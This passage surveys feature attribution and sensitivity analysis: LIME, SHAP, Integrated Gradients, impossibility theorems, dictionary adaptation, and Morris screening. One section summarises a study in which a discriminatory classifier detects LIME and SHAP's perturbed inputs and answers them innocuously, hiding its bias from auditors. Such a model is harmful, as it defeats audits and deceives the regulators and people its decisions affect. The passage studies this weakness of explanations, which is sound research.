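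The weights can matter as much as the altered inputs. Suppose that LIME uses all eight on-or-off combinations at (1, 1, 1), with zero as "off", so the model's outputs are the same for every σ. LIME gives x2 and x3 a score of 3 each when σ is very small, as occlusion does. The scores fall to about 2.2 at σ = 1 and to 1.5 when σ is very large, which matches SHAP.

The methods give these scores for the running example:

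| Method | Scores at (0, 0, 0) | Scores at (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion to zero | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 3, 3) |
| LIME with symmetric noise, no bins | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 3, 3) |
| RISE, hiding half the features at zero | (0, 0, 0) | (1.75, 2, 2) |
| SHAP, uniform background | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1.5, 1.5) |

None of the scores at the centre shows that moving x2 and x3 together can change the output by 3. Occlusion and RISE have nothing to remove there, and SHAP has no difference to divide among the inputs because the output equals the average. At (1, 1, 1), SHAP divides the interaction sensibly, but it gives x2 a score of 1.5, whereas setting x2 to zero lowers the output by 3.

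### Two ways to fill in missing features

The Shapley formula leaves v(S) open, and when features are correlated, the choice of filling can change the scores. The two random draws that Fumagalli and colleagues describe correspond to *marginal* filling, which ignores the features still present, and *conditional* filling, which matches them:

marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

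Suppose a price model returns a home's floor area. Floor area and number of rooms each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. For a home with a value of 1 on both, marginal filling gives floor area a score of 1 and rooms a score of 0. With conditional filling, knowing only the number of rooms raises the expected floor area from 0 to 0.8, so floor area scores 0.6 and rooms 0.4, although the model never uses the number of rooms.

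Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional filling, but KernelSHAP approximates it with marginal filling by assuming that the features are independent. Covert and colleagues argue that only conditional filling is consistent with the rules of probability. Conditional filling suits someone who wants to know what information each feature carries about the output, but it is less suitable for an auditor checking whether the model uses race, because race could get a high score merely by being correlated with postcode. Marginal filling avoids that error, but it runs the model on unrealistic combinations of features, such as twenty rooms in thirty square metres.

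### Inputs that the model never met

Images with grey squares, sentences with missing words and descriptions of impossible homes all test a model on kinds of input that were rare or absent in its training data. Deleting a word may leave a sentence ungrammatical, or fluent but with a different meaning. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that alterations can also add false evidence. If an oval piece of a photograph appears on a plain background, a classifier may confidently label it a balloon.

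Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, note that masking can create artefacts that take an image outside the normal range of data, where the network's output may be arbitrary. They say it is unclear how much this distorts tests of attribution methods, because either the loss of a feature or the artefacts could lower the output.

A deliberate attack shows how badly these inputs can mislead. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019, published 2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues imagined a company that wants to deploy a discriminatory classifier and hide this from a regulator. They plotted real records alongside the altered copies that LIME generates, found that the two groups were well separated, and trained a detector to distinguish them. Their system used a classifier that decided purely on race or gender when the detector judged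 an input to be real, and an innocuous classifier when it judged the input to be artificial.

They tested the attack on three datasets: COMPAS, which contains criminal records and risk scores for 6,172 defendants in Florida, a dataset on crime in 1,994 American communities, and one on 1,000 German loan applicants. The innocuous classifier relied on a decoy feature unrelated to race, or for the German data on the size of the loan payments relative to income. This is how often the attack moved the top score from the sensitive feature to the decoy:

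| Dataset | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% |

In one COMPAS case, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0, while the decoy feature's went from 0 to 0.42. Changing LIME's kernel width from 0.15 to 0.95 times the square root of the number of features did not affect the attack. The attack was somewhat less effective against SHAP when the innocuous classifier combined two decoy features, removing race from first place in only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of communities.

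The system disguised to fool LIME made the same decisions as the original on all the real test cases. The one disguised to fool SHAP matched the original on only 91% of COMPAS cases, 80% of loan applicants and 75% of communities, so it lost some of the discrimination it was meant to preserve. The attack also depended on the detector's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1. LIME became very vulnerable once the score passed 0.8. SHAP began to fail at about 0.45, but more gradually.

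The experiment shows that LIME and SHAP scores can depend almost entirely on a model's behaviour on inputs that will never occur. The original classifiers were extreme, and comparing their real decisions by race or gender would have revealed the bias immediately. Most developers are not trying to deceive anyone and build no hidden switch into their models, but training does not constrain how those models behave on inputs that never occur.

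In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the COMPAS attack with nearly identical results and tried multiplying each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. The product identified race reliably until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, after which its reliability declined gradually. They tested it only against detectors designed to fool LIME or SHAP separately, and acknowledge that a fair test needs a detector designed to fool the combination. Multiplication also hides the direction of an effect, since two negative scores have a positive product.

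### Making the altered inputs realistic

A more direct remedy is to replace the removed features with plausible values. Covert and colleagues describe several methods that attempt this. FIDO-CA removes part of an image and uses a generative model to fill the gap with content that matches the rest. Prediction Difference Analysis, a simpler method, bases the replacement values only on neighbouring pixels. If the filled-in images were indistinguishable from real ones, a detector like the one Slack and colleagues built would fail.

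In-filling needs a second model, whose errors affect the scores and whose sampling adds computation. It can also understate a feature's importance by replacing it with a similar one. If the generator replaces a dog's face with another dog's face, the output may hardly change, and the face will get a low score. Blurring takes less computation than generating, but Covert and colleagues note that it fails to remove large shapes such as mountains.

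For tabular data, the equivalent is to sample the removed features from their distribution conditional on the retained ones. This distribution is hard to estimate because every set of retained features needs its own, and sampling from it gives credit to features that the model does not use, such as the number of rooms in the price model. It also does not address interactions. The features in the running example are independent, so realistic filling leaves every score in the table above unchanged.

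Another option is to train a surrogate that predicts the original model's output from whichever features are available. Each set of features then takes one forward pass of the surrogate, instead of one pass of the original model for every background case, but the explanation also includes the surrogate's errors.

Developers can also train the model with features missing, so that it learns to treat a zero or a grey patch as absent information. This must happen before deployment, so an outside auditor with a finished model cannot use this method. Gevaert and colleagues point out that a finished model retrained on masked images may rely on different parts of the picture than the original did, and that the shape and position of the masked area can still be informative. An explanation of the retrained model may therefore be wrong about the deployed one.

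## Do attribution scores predict what happens when the input changes?

Income has a large negative score in the explanation of Peter's rejection, but that score is only income's share of the difference between Peter's output and the baseline's. His adviser can't conclude from the score alone that a higher income would help. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no way of inferring a model's response to a changed input from SHAP or Integrated Gradients scores works for every model.

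### Same output, same score, opposite response

When a model has only one feature, x, SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give x a score equal to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline distribution. For example, if f(x) = x and the baseline is uniform from −1 to 1, the score at x = 0.1 is 0.1 − 0 = 0.1.

Now add 3.2·(x − 0.5) to the output wherever x is above 0.5. The new model matches the old one everywhere below 0.5, and it still increases over the whole range. But the addition raises the average output by 0.2, so the score at 0.1 falls to −0.1. A third model, 0.2 − x, decreases everywhere and gets the same score:

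| Model | Output at 0.1 | Average output | Score at 0.1 | Slope at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| x, plus 3.2·(x − 0.5) above 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 1 |
| 0.2 − x | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −1 |

The last two models have the same output and the same score, so these numbers don't show whether raising x would raise or lower the output.

Even for the simplest of the three models, the sign of the score does not always show whether raising x would raise or lower the output. At x = −0.1, the score is −0.1, although raising x still raises the output. For an increasing one-feature model, the sign depends only on whether the output is above or below average.

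### The impossibility theorem

The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. One is completeness, which for a distribution of baselines means that the scores add up to the output minus the average output over that distribution:

Σ φ_i = f(x) − E[f(B)]

Here φ_i is the score of feature i and B is a random baseline. The other property, *linearity*, applies to models that are sums of one-feature functions, f = f_1(x_1) + … + f_M(x_M). A linear method gives each feature the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The plain gradient, LIME and occlusion are not complete, so the theorem does not cover them.

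The proof also needs two assumptions. First, the class of possible models must be rich enough that changing a model far from the case can leave it unchanged nearby. Piecewise linear functions with enough pieces meet this condition, and ReLU networks can represent them. Second, the baseline distribution must put some probability outside the neighbourhood of the case, as the training data or an all-black image normally would.

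Suppose that a user wants to decide between two hypotheses about the model near the case, for example that raising income raises the output or that it lowers it. A test is any rule that takes the scores and picks one of the hypotheses, possibly with some randomness. Its *specificity* is the probability that it picks the first hypothesis when that one is true, and its *sensitivity* is the probability that it picks the second when that one is true. Both refer to the model on which the test does worst. The theorem states that

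sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A user who ignores the scores and tosses a fair coin gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so in the worst case using the scores is no better than guessing.

The proof generalises the table above. It starts with two models, one for which the first hypothesis is true and one for which the second is true. It then changes one of them outside the neighbourhood until its average output gives it the same score as the other. This always works with a single feature, because completeness fixes the score as the output minus the average output. With many features, the proof builds both models as sums of one-feature functions, and linearity allows each function to be changed separately until all the scores match.

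The test now receives identical scores for both models, so it picks the second hypothesis with the same probability q in either case. Its sensitivity is at most q and its specificity at most 1 − q, so the two sum to at most 1. No other rule for reading the scores can exceed this limit, because the scores don't contain the information needed to tell the models apart.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients still correctly divide the difference between the model's output for Peter and its output for the baseline. The theorem shows only that we can't, in general, use that division to infer what would happen if Peter's income changed. Such failures can be common. Bilodeau and colleagues derive a setting in which the score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time.

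### Experiments on recourse and spurious features

Bilodeau and colleagues also looked for these failures in networks that were not designed to fail. In experiments first published in 2022, they trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and tested whether the scores could support two practical tasks.

In *recourse*, a user wants to know which way to move a feature to get a better output, and would naturally use the sign of the feature's score to decide. In the *spurious-feature* task, the user wants to know whether the model relies on a feature that should be irrelevant, such as the background of a photograph. A score near zero would suggest that the model does not.

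Integrated Gradients and SHAP often did little better than guessing, as the theorem allows. This result matters more than the constructed examples because ordinary training produced these networks. But the tests were small by today's standards, and they do not establish how often the scores would mislead users of current models.

### Why the gradient works for tiny changes

The slopes in the table above (1, 1 and −1) distinguish the models that the attribution scores do not, because a non-zero slope gives the correct direction of the output's change for any small enough change in the input.

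How small an input change must be for attribution scores to predict its effect depends on the model. Bilodeau and colleagues show that no single distance works for every model in a rich class, because the class always includes one whose output changes direction within that distance. For example, a model might rise with slope 1 at x = 0.1, peak at 0.11 and then fall with slope −1. Its gradient at 0.1 is positive, but moving x from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the output by 0.08.

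### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task, then running the model on the relevant inputs. For Peter's adviser, this takes two forward passes, one at each income. Running the model at a few dozen evenly spaced values of one feature may be enough to show how the output responds across that feature's range.

It takes many more queries to search all combinations of several features. Suppose that the adviser wants to know whether any combination of modest changes to ten features would win approval. The adviser could try combinations at random. If approval occurs in a fraction p of the region, n random queries all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. Keeping this probability below α takes roughly

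n ≈ ln(1/α) / p

queries when p is small. If the zone of interest is a box that spans a fraction r of the region's width in each of M directions, then p = r^M, so the cost grows exponentially with the number of features.

Bilodeau and colleagues give a figure of about 20,000 queries for ten features. By the formula above, that many queries would have a 95% chance of hitting a box about 41% as wide as the region in every direction. With twenty features, the same chance of hitting a box of that relative width would take about 130 million queries. For comparison, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 altered copies for a single LIME explanation. Running 20,000 queries is practical for a small tabular model but can take a lot of computation for a large network.

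The figure of 20,000 also assumes the highest output is not at the edge of the region. A box centred on a corner has only half its width inside the region in each direction. With ten features, this makes the target 2^10 = 1,024 times smaller and raises the number of queries needed to about 20 million. Maxima are often at corners. The running example reaches its highest output of 4 at (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, −1), and any model that rises or falls steadily with every feature also peaks at a corner. An analyst who knows the model behaves this way can test the corners directly and avoid most of these queries.

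### Explanations that fail in some neighbourhood

The plain gradient and LIME escape the impossibility theorem, but not the result by Han and colleagues that a linear explanation of a non-linear model must fit badly in some neighbourhood. To measure how badly, let G be the set of formulas g that a method can use to stand in for the model f, and define the distance from the model to that set as

d = min over g in G of [ max over x of loss(f(x), g(x)) ]

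Each formula in G has a worst error over all inputs, and d is the smallest of these. Every explanation is one of the formulas in G, so its worst error is at least d. Any neighbourhood around the input where that error occurs includes the error, so every explanation has some neighbourhood in which its largest error is at least d.

In the running example, d is 3 for linear formulas with absolute error as the loss. The theorem does not show where the bad neighbourhood is or how likely a real input is to fall in it. The failure may not matter if that neighbourhood contains only unrealistic inputs, such as thirty-square-metre homes with twenty rooms.

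In tests by Han and colleagues in 2022, the choice of neighbourhood affected which attribution methods did best. They explained 100 predictions of a small neural network trained on national life-expectancy data with 20 features, then changed the features that each method had ranked as least important. If the ranking is good, this should leave the output almost unchanged. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. A benchmark that uses only one kind of change therefore favours the methods built around that kind.

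Setting features to zero can miss a response altogether. Han and colleagues illustrate this with sine functions. For example, sin(πx) is zero at both x = 1 and x = 0, so occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP with a zero baseline give x a score of zero, although the output rises to 1 halfway between those points.

### VARSHAP and local variance

One response to Bilodeau and colleagues is to stop comparing the case being explained with distant inputs. In *VARSHAP*, Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) first demonstrate the problem on simulated patients in three groups, A, B and C. In one dataset, the outcome is X1 + 0.2·X2 for everyone. In another, the outcome for group C is X1 − 0.05·X1·X2, and the other groups are unchanged. They trained a neural network on each dataset and explained the prediction for a patient at the centre of group A, where both datasets follow the same rule. SHAP's score for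 X2 was positive for the first network and negative for the second. The impossibility proof uses the same kind of distant change, but here the change came from ordinary training on different data.

VARSHAP keeps the Shapley formula but replaces the average output with the variance of the output under random noise centred on the case:

φ_j = Σ_S w(S)·[ Var(S ∪ {j}) − Var(S) ]

Var(S) is the variance when the features in S keep their values and the others receive noise, and w(S) is the usual Shapley weight. Holding an important feature fixed reduces the variance a lot, so scores are normally negative, and larger magnitudes indicate greater importance. In the patient example, VARSHAP's and LIME's scores both stayed much more consistent than SHAP's.

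At the centre of the running example, VARSHAP also detects the interaction between x2 and x3, which every method in the earlier comparison missed. If the noise in each feature has variance s², the sizes of the scores are s² for x1 and 4.5·s⁴ each for x2 and x3. With a standard deviation of 0.1, x1 accounts for 92% of the total. With noise as wide as the full input distribution (s² = 1/3), the sizes are 0.33 for x1 and 0.5 each for x2 and x3. VARSHAP therefore exposes the interaction only if the analyst chooses noise as large as the changes of interest.

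The theorem does not apply to VARSHAP because VARSHAP's scores add up to a variance instead of a difference in output. However, the scores also do not show the direction of the effect. The models x and 0.2 − x vary equally under noise, so they get identical scores, and Peter's adviser still cannot tell whether income should go up or down.

Its test results are mixed as well. Gajewski and colleagues compared eight versions of VARSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME on handwritten digits, wine quality and data from Parkinson's patients. The best VARSHAP versions had an average rank of 3.39, against 3.74 for the best KernelSHAP, but their advantage came from measures of stability and conciseness. KernelSHAP or LIME came first on all six measures of faithfulness, which assess whether the highlighted features really drive the output.

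### Explanations under a shifted input distribution

The theorems so far concern a single input or the inputs near it. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proves a result about what happens to an explanation when the mix of inputs changes. Here, an explanation is itself a predictor, such as a simplified formula that someone uses in place of the true model.

Suppose that the average losses of the explanation and the true model differ by at most ε on the original distribution P. Suppose also that there is a region A where the explanation's average loss is higher by at least δ. Now shift the distribution so that a share λ of the inputs comes from A and the rest from P. The explanation's extra loss is then at least

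λ·δ − ε

The true model's average loss changes by at most λ times the largest possible loss, so the model can remain accurate while the explanation fails.

In the running example, suppose that x2 and x3 are both 0 in 99% of cases and both 1 in the other 1%, and that someone explains the model as x1 alone. The explanation's squared error is 9 in the rare cases and 0 elsewhere, for an average of 0.09. A shift with λ = 0.1 raises the share of rare cases to 10.9% and the average error to 0.98. The theorem guarantees at least 0.1 × 9 − 0.09 = 0.81.

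The proof is simple arithmetic on averages and relies mostly on the assumption that a bad region exists. It applies to any imperfect predictor, even one that isn't called an explanation. It does not apply directly to SHAP scores, because the scores for one case can't be used to predict others until someone turns them into a formula.

Li also generated 10,000 credit scores from a linear formula with four features, trained several kinds of model to low error and compared their SHAP values. The formula makes the share of available credit in use slightly more important than past delinquencies, but the SHAP values for a convolutional network reversed the order. SHAP may have been right about each model, since accurate models can use the features differently. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that for pairs of collinear features, which carry nearly the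 same information, the ranking is effectively a coin flip. They recommend averaging SHAP values over an ensemble of models. The average describes the data more consistently, but a bank explaining Peter's rejection has to explain the particular model it used.

### Dictionaries that no longer fit

Distribution shift also affects tools that explain a network's internal activations. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions from a learned dictionary, and researchers hope these directions will correspond to recognisable concepts. A *transcoder* uses an MLP block's input to represent the block's output in the same way. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the model reads text unlike the text used to build the dictionary.

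They define the *faithfulness gap* Δ as the distance between the dictionary's main directions and those of the activations on the new text. They prove that the avoidable loss from projecting the activations onto the dictionary's main directions lies between two multiples of Δ². In a small test network, both the gap and the reconstruction error grew as they shifted the inputs further.

Their remedy rotates the dictionary towards the new directions and then refits its entries, leaving unchanged which entries switch on and how strongly. For GPT-2 Small, this took half a second and about 2,000 activations, while retraining took about 39 minutes and 100 million tokens. To test the result, they removed the 32 entries with the highest attributions and measured the normalised drop in the model's output score. A larger drop means that the explanation had identified parts that really mattered. These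 are the results for transcoders:

| Model and text | Original dictionary | Retrained | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, newer web pages | 1.017 | 1.118 | 1.494 |
| GPT-2 Small, financial filings | 1.025 | 1.034 | 1.618 |
| GPT-2 Small, prompts that induce false answers | 0.737 | 0.528 | 0.963 |
| Pythia-1.4B, newer web pages | 1.091 | 1.315 | 1.354 |
| Pythia-1.4B, financial filings | 0.828 | 0.821 | 1.652 |
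| Pythia-1.4B, prompts that induce false answers | 1.021 | 1.393 | 1.693 |

In one prompt where the model should predict "American", the original dictionary's top three entries appeared to make nationality words less likely, with a combined score of −0.55. After the dictionary was adapted, the same entries scored +1.39. The network had not changed, so an analyst relying on the old dictionary would have got the direction of their effect wrong.

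These comparisons all use shifted text, so they are better evidence that adaptation helps than of how much damage the shift did. The benefit was also tiny on the larger Llama-3.1-8B, where a sparse autoencoder's score rose only from 0.789 to 0.794. Closing the geometric gap is not enough by itself. On GPT-2 Small, rotation without refitting reduced the gap to zero but lowered the score on the false-answer prompts from 0.74 to 0.44.

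### How far the theorems apply to trained networks

A worst-case theorem shows that a class contains some bad model, but training may have kept the particular model a bank uses far from that worst case. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) make the role of the class explicit. They start with all the functions in the class that could have produced a given prediction, then keep only those that would also have produced the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex, as measured by how well its functions can fit random labels.

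By this definition, a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any bounded differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if it could be any decision tree. The gradient becomes informative when the model's slopes and curvature are known to be low, and SHAP becomes informative when the trees are shallow. Small ripples in a function are enough to make its gradient useless. For example, x + 0.01·sin(1000x) stays within 0.01 of a straight line, but its slope varies between −9 and 11.

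Günther and colleagues conclude that local explanations provide no tangible information about complex models such as deep neural networks. This conclusion goes further than their proofs, which cover every function a model class could contain. Training on real data produces a much smaller set of functions, and an explanation can be uninformative over the whole class but informative over that set. The patching experiments on language models suggest that local explanations vary widely in how informative they are about real networks, since the gradient's estimates were good for some components and almost useless for others.

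Training may not remove the problem, because it constrains a model mainly where there are data, while SHAP with marginal filling averages over combinations of feature values that may never have occurred. The patient example shows that a distant group can reverse a score even when no one is trying to deceive. Someone who wants to use attributions to predict the effects of changes therefore needs evidence about the particular network, which they can get by making some of those changes and comparing the results with the scores.

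Günther and colleagues suggest that developers supply part of this evidence, by disclosing limits on how sharply the model can change or by certifying that an explanation holds throughout a stated region. They doubt that current local explanations would satisfy Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions. For Peter, a certificate might guarantee that the slope for income stays positive up to 10,000 above his present salary. He would then know that a raise of up to that amount could not lower his score.

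## One-at-a-time tests, Morris screening and averaged derivatives

A regulator who wants to know which features drive the scores of all applicants faces much the same problem as an engineer whose simulator has dozens of uncertain parameters. Both need to know how the output responds over the whole range of possible inputs. Many simulator users try to find out by changing one parameter at a time. They run the model with every parameter at its most likely value, then move one parameter to its minimum and its maximum, put it back, and go on to the next. With k parameters this takes 2k + 1 runs. A typical score is the change in output per unit of change in the parameter:

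score_i = (y_i,max − y_i,min) / (x_i,max − x_i,min)

Here y_i,max is the output when parameter i is at its maximum and the others are at their usual values. Medical researchers often show the changes in a *tornado plot*, a bar chart of how far the output moves when each assumption changes by a fixed amount in either direction.

In the running example, changing one input at a time from the centre gives only the slopes, (1, 0, 0), and misses the interaction between x2 and x3, even when the steps reach the edge of the range.

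### How little of the input space these tests reach

Saltelli and Annoni made a geometric case against one-at-a-time tests in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010). If the possible inputs form a cube, moving one feature at a time from the centre to its limit reaches the middle of each face but never a corner. All the points reached lie within the sphere that just touches the faces. That sphere fills about half of the cube when there are three features, but only 0.25% when there are ten. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019) therefore conclude in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* that one-at-a-time tests with ten features leave more than 99.75% of the input space unexplored. The 99.75% figure counts the whole sphere as explored, although the tests cover only the lines that cross at its centre.

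One-at-a-time tests cannot reveal interactions, however many are run, because they never move two features away from their usual values together. Unexplored volume is not quite the problem, since a thousand random points in ten dimensions also leave nearly all of the space empty.

Saltelli and colleagues accept one-at-a-time tests only for models known to be linear. Such tests would also work for a sum of one-feature functions, even nonlinear ones, if the analyst tried enough values of each feature, because changing one feature would have the same effect whatever the values of the others. But analysts rarely know in advance that their model has this form.

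In *Screening*, Borgonovo and Rabitti describe an improvement that takes few model runs: testing from both ends of a change. For the move from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), changing one feature at a time from the start gives effects of (1, 0, 0). Changing one feature at a time back from (1, 1, 1) gives the occlusion scores, (1, 3, 3). The differences, (0, 3, 3), are the part of each feature's effect that comes from interactions. This takes eight runs, but it describes only one change between two points.

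### What highly cited papers do

To find out how common one-at-a-time tests are, Saltelli and colleagues searched the Scopus database for English-language journal articles from 2012 to 2017 that mentioned sensitivity analysis, models and uncertainty in the title, abstract or keywords. They found about 6,000 and took the 20 most cited from each of 19 subject areas, reasoning that a field's ordinary papers are unlikely to be more rigorous than its most cited ones. After allowing for overlaps, they read 324 papers and kept the 280 that contained a relevant analysis.

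The main result of the review by Saltelli and colleagues is that 42% of the sensitivity analyses they could classify failed to explore the input space properly. The preprint of their review (2017) shows that these 42% were one-at-a-time and the other 58% were global. Of all the papers, 34% used one-at-a-time designs, 41% used global ones, and 25% had an unclear method or no sensitivity analysis. More than 70% of the papers in immunology and microbiology used global methods, compared with about 10% in pharmacology and toxicology.

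Whether a one-at-a-time design is inadequate also depends on the model. The reviewers could confirm that the model was linear in only 7% of cases and could not tell in 32%. The share of papers with inadequate methods ranged from just over 20% to 65%, depending on how the reviewers treated the unclear cases.

The review shows that many influential papers could not have detected any strong interactions, but the word "false" in its title overstates this evidence. The reviewers judged how researchers had designed their analyses, not whether the results were wrong, and a one-at-a-time test can rank the inputs correctly if the interactions are weak.

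### Why modellers keep the practice

The most obvious attraction of one-at-a-time tests is that they are easy to interpret, because if only one parameter moved, it must have caused the change in output. Modellers also tend to trust their model near its usual settings and are reluctant to go far from them. Moving many parameters at once makes a simulator more likely to crash, although Saltelli and colleagues count this in favour of global analysis, since the crashes expose errors the modeller would want to fix.

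Other reasons are training and habit. Many modellers learned to think about sensitivity in terms of derivatives, and some lack the statistical training to run a global analysis or do not know the methods exist. Modellers also copy the highly cited papers in their field, which often use one-at-a-time tests.

Saltelli and colleagues also give a less innocent reason, which they take from the economist Edward Leamer. An honest global analysis may show that the output is too uncertain to be useful. A client who commissioned a cost-benefit study may not want to hear that the project could bring either large gains or large losses. Saltelli and colleagues offer all these explanations as speculation and did not survey modellers to test them.

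### The Morris method

In 1991 the statistician Max Morris proposed a method that keeps the simple comparisons of one-at-a-time testing but repeats them from many places. His paper, *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*, was about simulators with too many inputs for a detailed analysis. The aim is *screening*, which means separating the few inputs that matter from the many that do not. Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007), in *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models*, describe the procedure:

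1. Rescale each feature to run from 0 to 1 and divide its range into a few evenly spaced levels, such as four.
2. Choose a random point on this grid and run the model there.
3. Move one feature by a fixed step Δ and run the model again. Leave that feature at its new value, then move another, continuing in random order until every feature has moved once.
4. Repeat from r random starting points.

Each step gives one *elementary effect*, the change in output divided by the size of the step:

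EE_i = [ f(x with x_i raised by Δ) − f(x) ] / Δ

A path of k + 1 runs produces one effect for each of the k features, so r paths take r(k + 1) runs. With four levels, Δ is usually two thirds of the range. According to *Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015), Morris used only three or four starting points, while later researchers have discussed 10 to 50. Campolongo and colleagues suggest generating 500 to 1,000 possible paths and keeping the ten or so that are farthest apart, which covers the space better without more model runs.

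One path through the running example, with steps of 1 and without the grid, starts at (−0.5, −0.6, −1), where the output is 1.3. Raising x2 to 0.4 lowers the output to −1.7, an effect of −3. Raising x3 to 0 then brings it up to −0.5, an effect of 1.2. Finally, raising x1 to 0.5 brings it to 0.5, an effect of 1. On another path, the effect of x1 would still be 1, but the other two would be different, because the effect of x2 is always 3·x3 and that of x3 is 3·x2.

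The analyst then summarises each feature's effects in three numbers. If the starting points can fall anywhere in the range, the running example gives:

| Summary of the effects | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute value | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 0 | 1.73 | 1.73 |

The mean shows whether raising a feature tends to raise or lower the output. For x2 and x3 it is zero because their positive and negative effects cancel, as they did in SmoothGrad. An analyst who used only the mean would discard the two most important features.

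Campolongo and colleagues added the mean absolute value to prevent this. By this measure, raising x2 by 1 changes the output by 1.5 on average, up or down. These scores equal the SHAP scores at (1, 1, 1), but SHAP divides up a single output, whereas these are average effects over the whole range. If the mean and the mean absolute value are equal in size, the feature always moved the output in the same direction. If the mean is near zero but the mean absolute value is large, the direction depends on the values of the other features or on the feature's own starting value.

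The spread shows whether the effect is constant. For x1 it is zero, so x1 contributes the same amount per unit everywhere. The effects of x2 and x3 vary, which could mean an interaction or a curved response, and the spread cannot distinguish the two. With very small steps, a function that added 1.5·x2² would give x2 the same three scores without any interaction.

A four-level grid would also raise the scores of x2 and x3, to a mean absolute value of 2 and a spread of 2.24 for each, because half its points lie at the ends of the range, where this function's slopes are steepest.

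### What Morris screening costs and where it falls short

Morris screening is popular mainly because it needs few runs. *Application of sensitivity analysis in building energy simulations* (2012) estimates that a variance-based analysis of a model with 12 inputs needs 14,000 runs or more, about a hundred times as many as a Morris analysis. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) applies the method to a model of material strength with 44 runs. *Mathematical modeling and sensitivity analysis of hypoxia-activated drugs* (2025) also uses it because it requires less computation.

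For models with hundreds or thousands of features, Campolongo and colleagues move groups of features together, which needs one step per group. They tried this on a test function with nine features in three groups, each with one important feature and two unimportant ones. The groups scored 8.1, 7.1 and 6.4. The groups' true total indices, the shares of output variance that involve each group, were 0.44, 0.39 and 0.43. The method correctly found that the groups were similarly important but put the last two in the wrong order.

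This is typical of the method. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) describes its results as only semi-quantitative and the method as weak on interactions. A score of 1.5 is a rate of change and does not measure what share of the output's uncertainty a feature accounts for.

Morris screening also ignores correlations between features, so an analysis of the house-price model would include many thirty-square-metre homes with twenty rooms.

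### Averaging the squared slopes

If the Morris step shrinks towards zero, the elementary effect becomes the slope. *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures* average the square of this slope over the input distribution:

ν_i = E[ (∂f/∂x_i)² ]

The slopes of the running example are 1, 3·x3 and 3·x2. The average of x2² or x3² over the range is 1/3, so the ν scores, which are the averages of the squared slopes, are (1, 3, 3). For very small steps, ν is the square of the Morris mean plus the square of the spread. For x2, this is 0² + 1.73² ≈ 3.

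Backpropagation computes the slopes for a neural network. For other smooth models, an analyst can estimate them with k + 1 model runs at each sampled point.

The main advantage over Morris's scores is a proven link to the total index, the share of output variance due to a feature together with all its interactions. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, survey the results, which assume that the features are independent. If V is the variance of the output, then

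total index of feature i ≤ C·ν_i / V

The constant C depends only on the distribution of that feature. It is the variance for a normal distribution and w²/π² for a uniform distribution of width w.

Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2016), in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, explain why the bound holds. The *Poincaré inequality* limits how much a function g of one feature can vary if its slopes are small:

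Var(g) ≤ C·E[ (g′)² ]

We apply the inequality to the model as a function of x_i alone, holding all the other features fixed. The left side is then the variance that x_i causes at those values of the other features. Averaging both sides over the other features turns the left side into all the variance that involves x_i, including its interactions, and the right side into C·ν_i. Dividing by V gives the bound.

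In the running example, each range has width 2, so C is 4/π², or about 0.405, and V is 4/3. The results are:

| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average squared slope | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Upper bound on the total index | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| True total index | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The true indices add up to more than 1 because the interaction counts towards both x2 and x3. The bound ranks the features correctly but is about 22% too high for each. Kucherenko and Iooss show that the bound is too high by this much whenever the function is linear in a uniformly distributed feature with the others held fixed.

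An upper bound is most useful when it is small (below 5%, say), because the analyst can then fix that feature at any reasonable value and lose little, without calculating the total index. Estimating the bound reliably requires enough sample points. In a four-feature test by Kucherenko and Iooss, estimates from fewer than 30 points sometimes fell below the true index, so they were not safe upper bounds.

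### When the bound is loose

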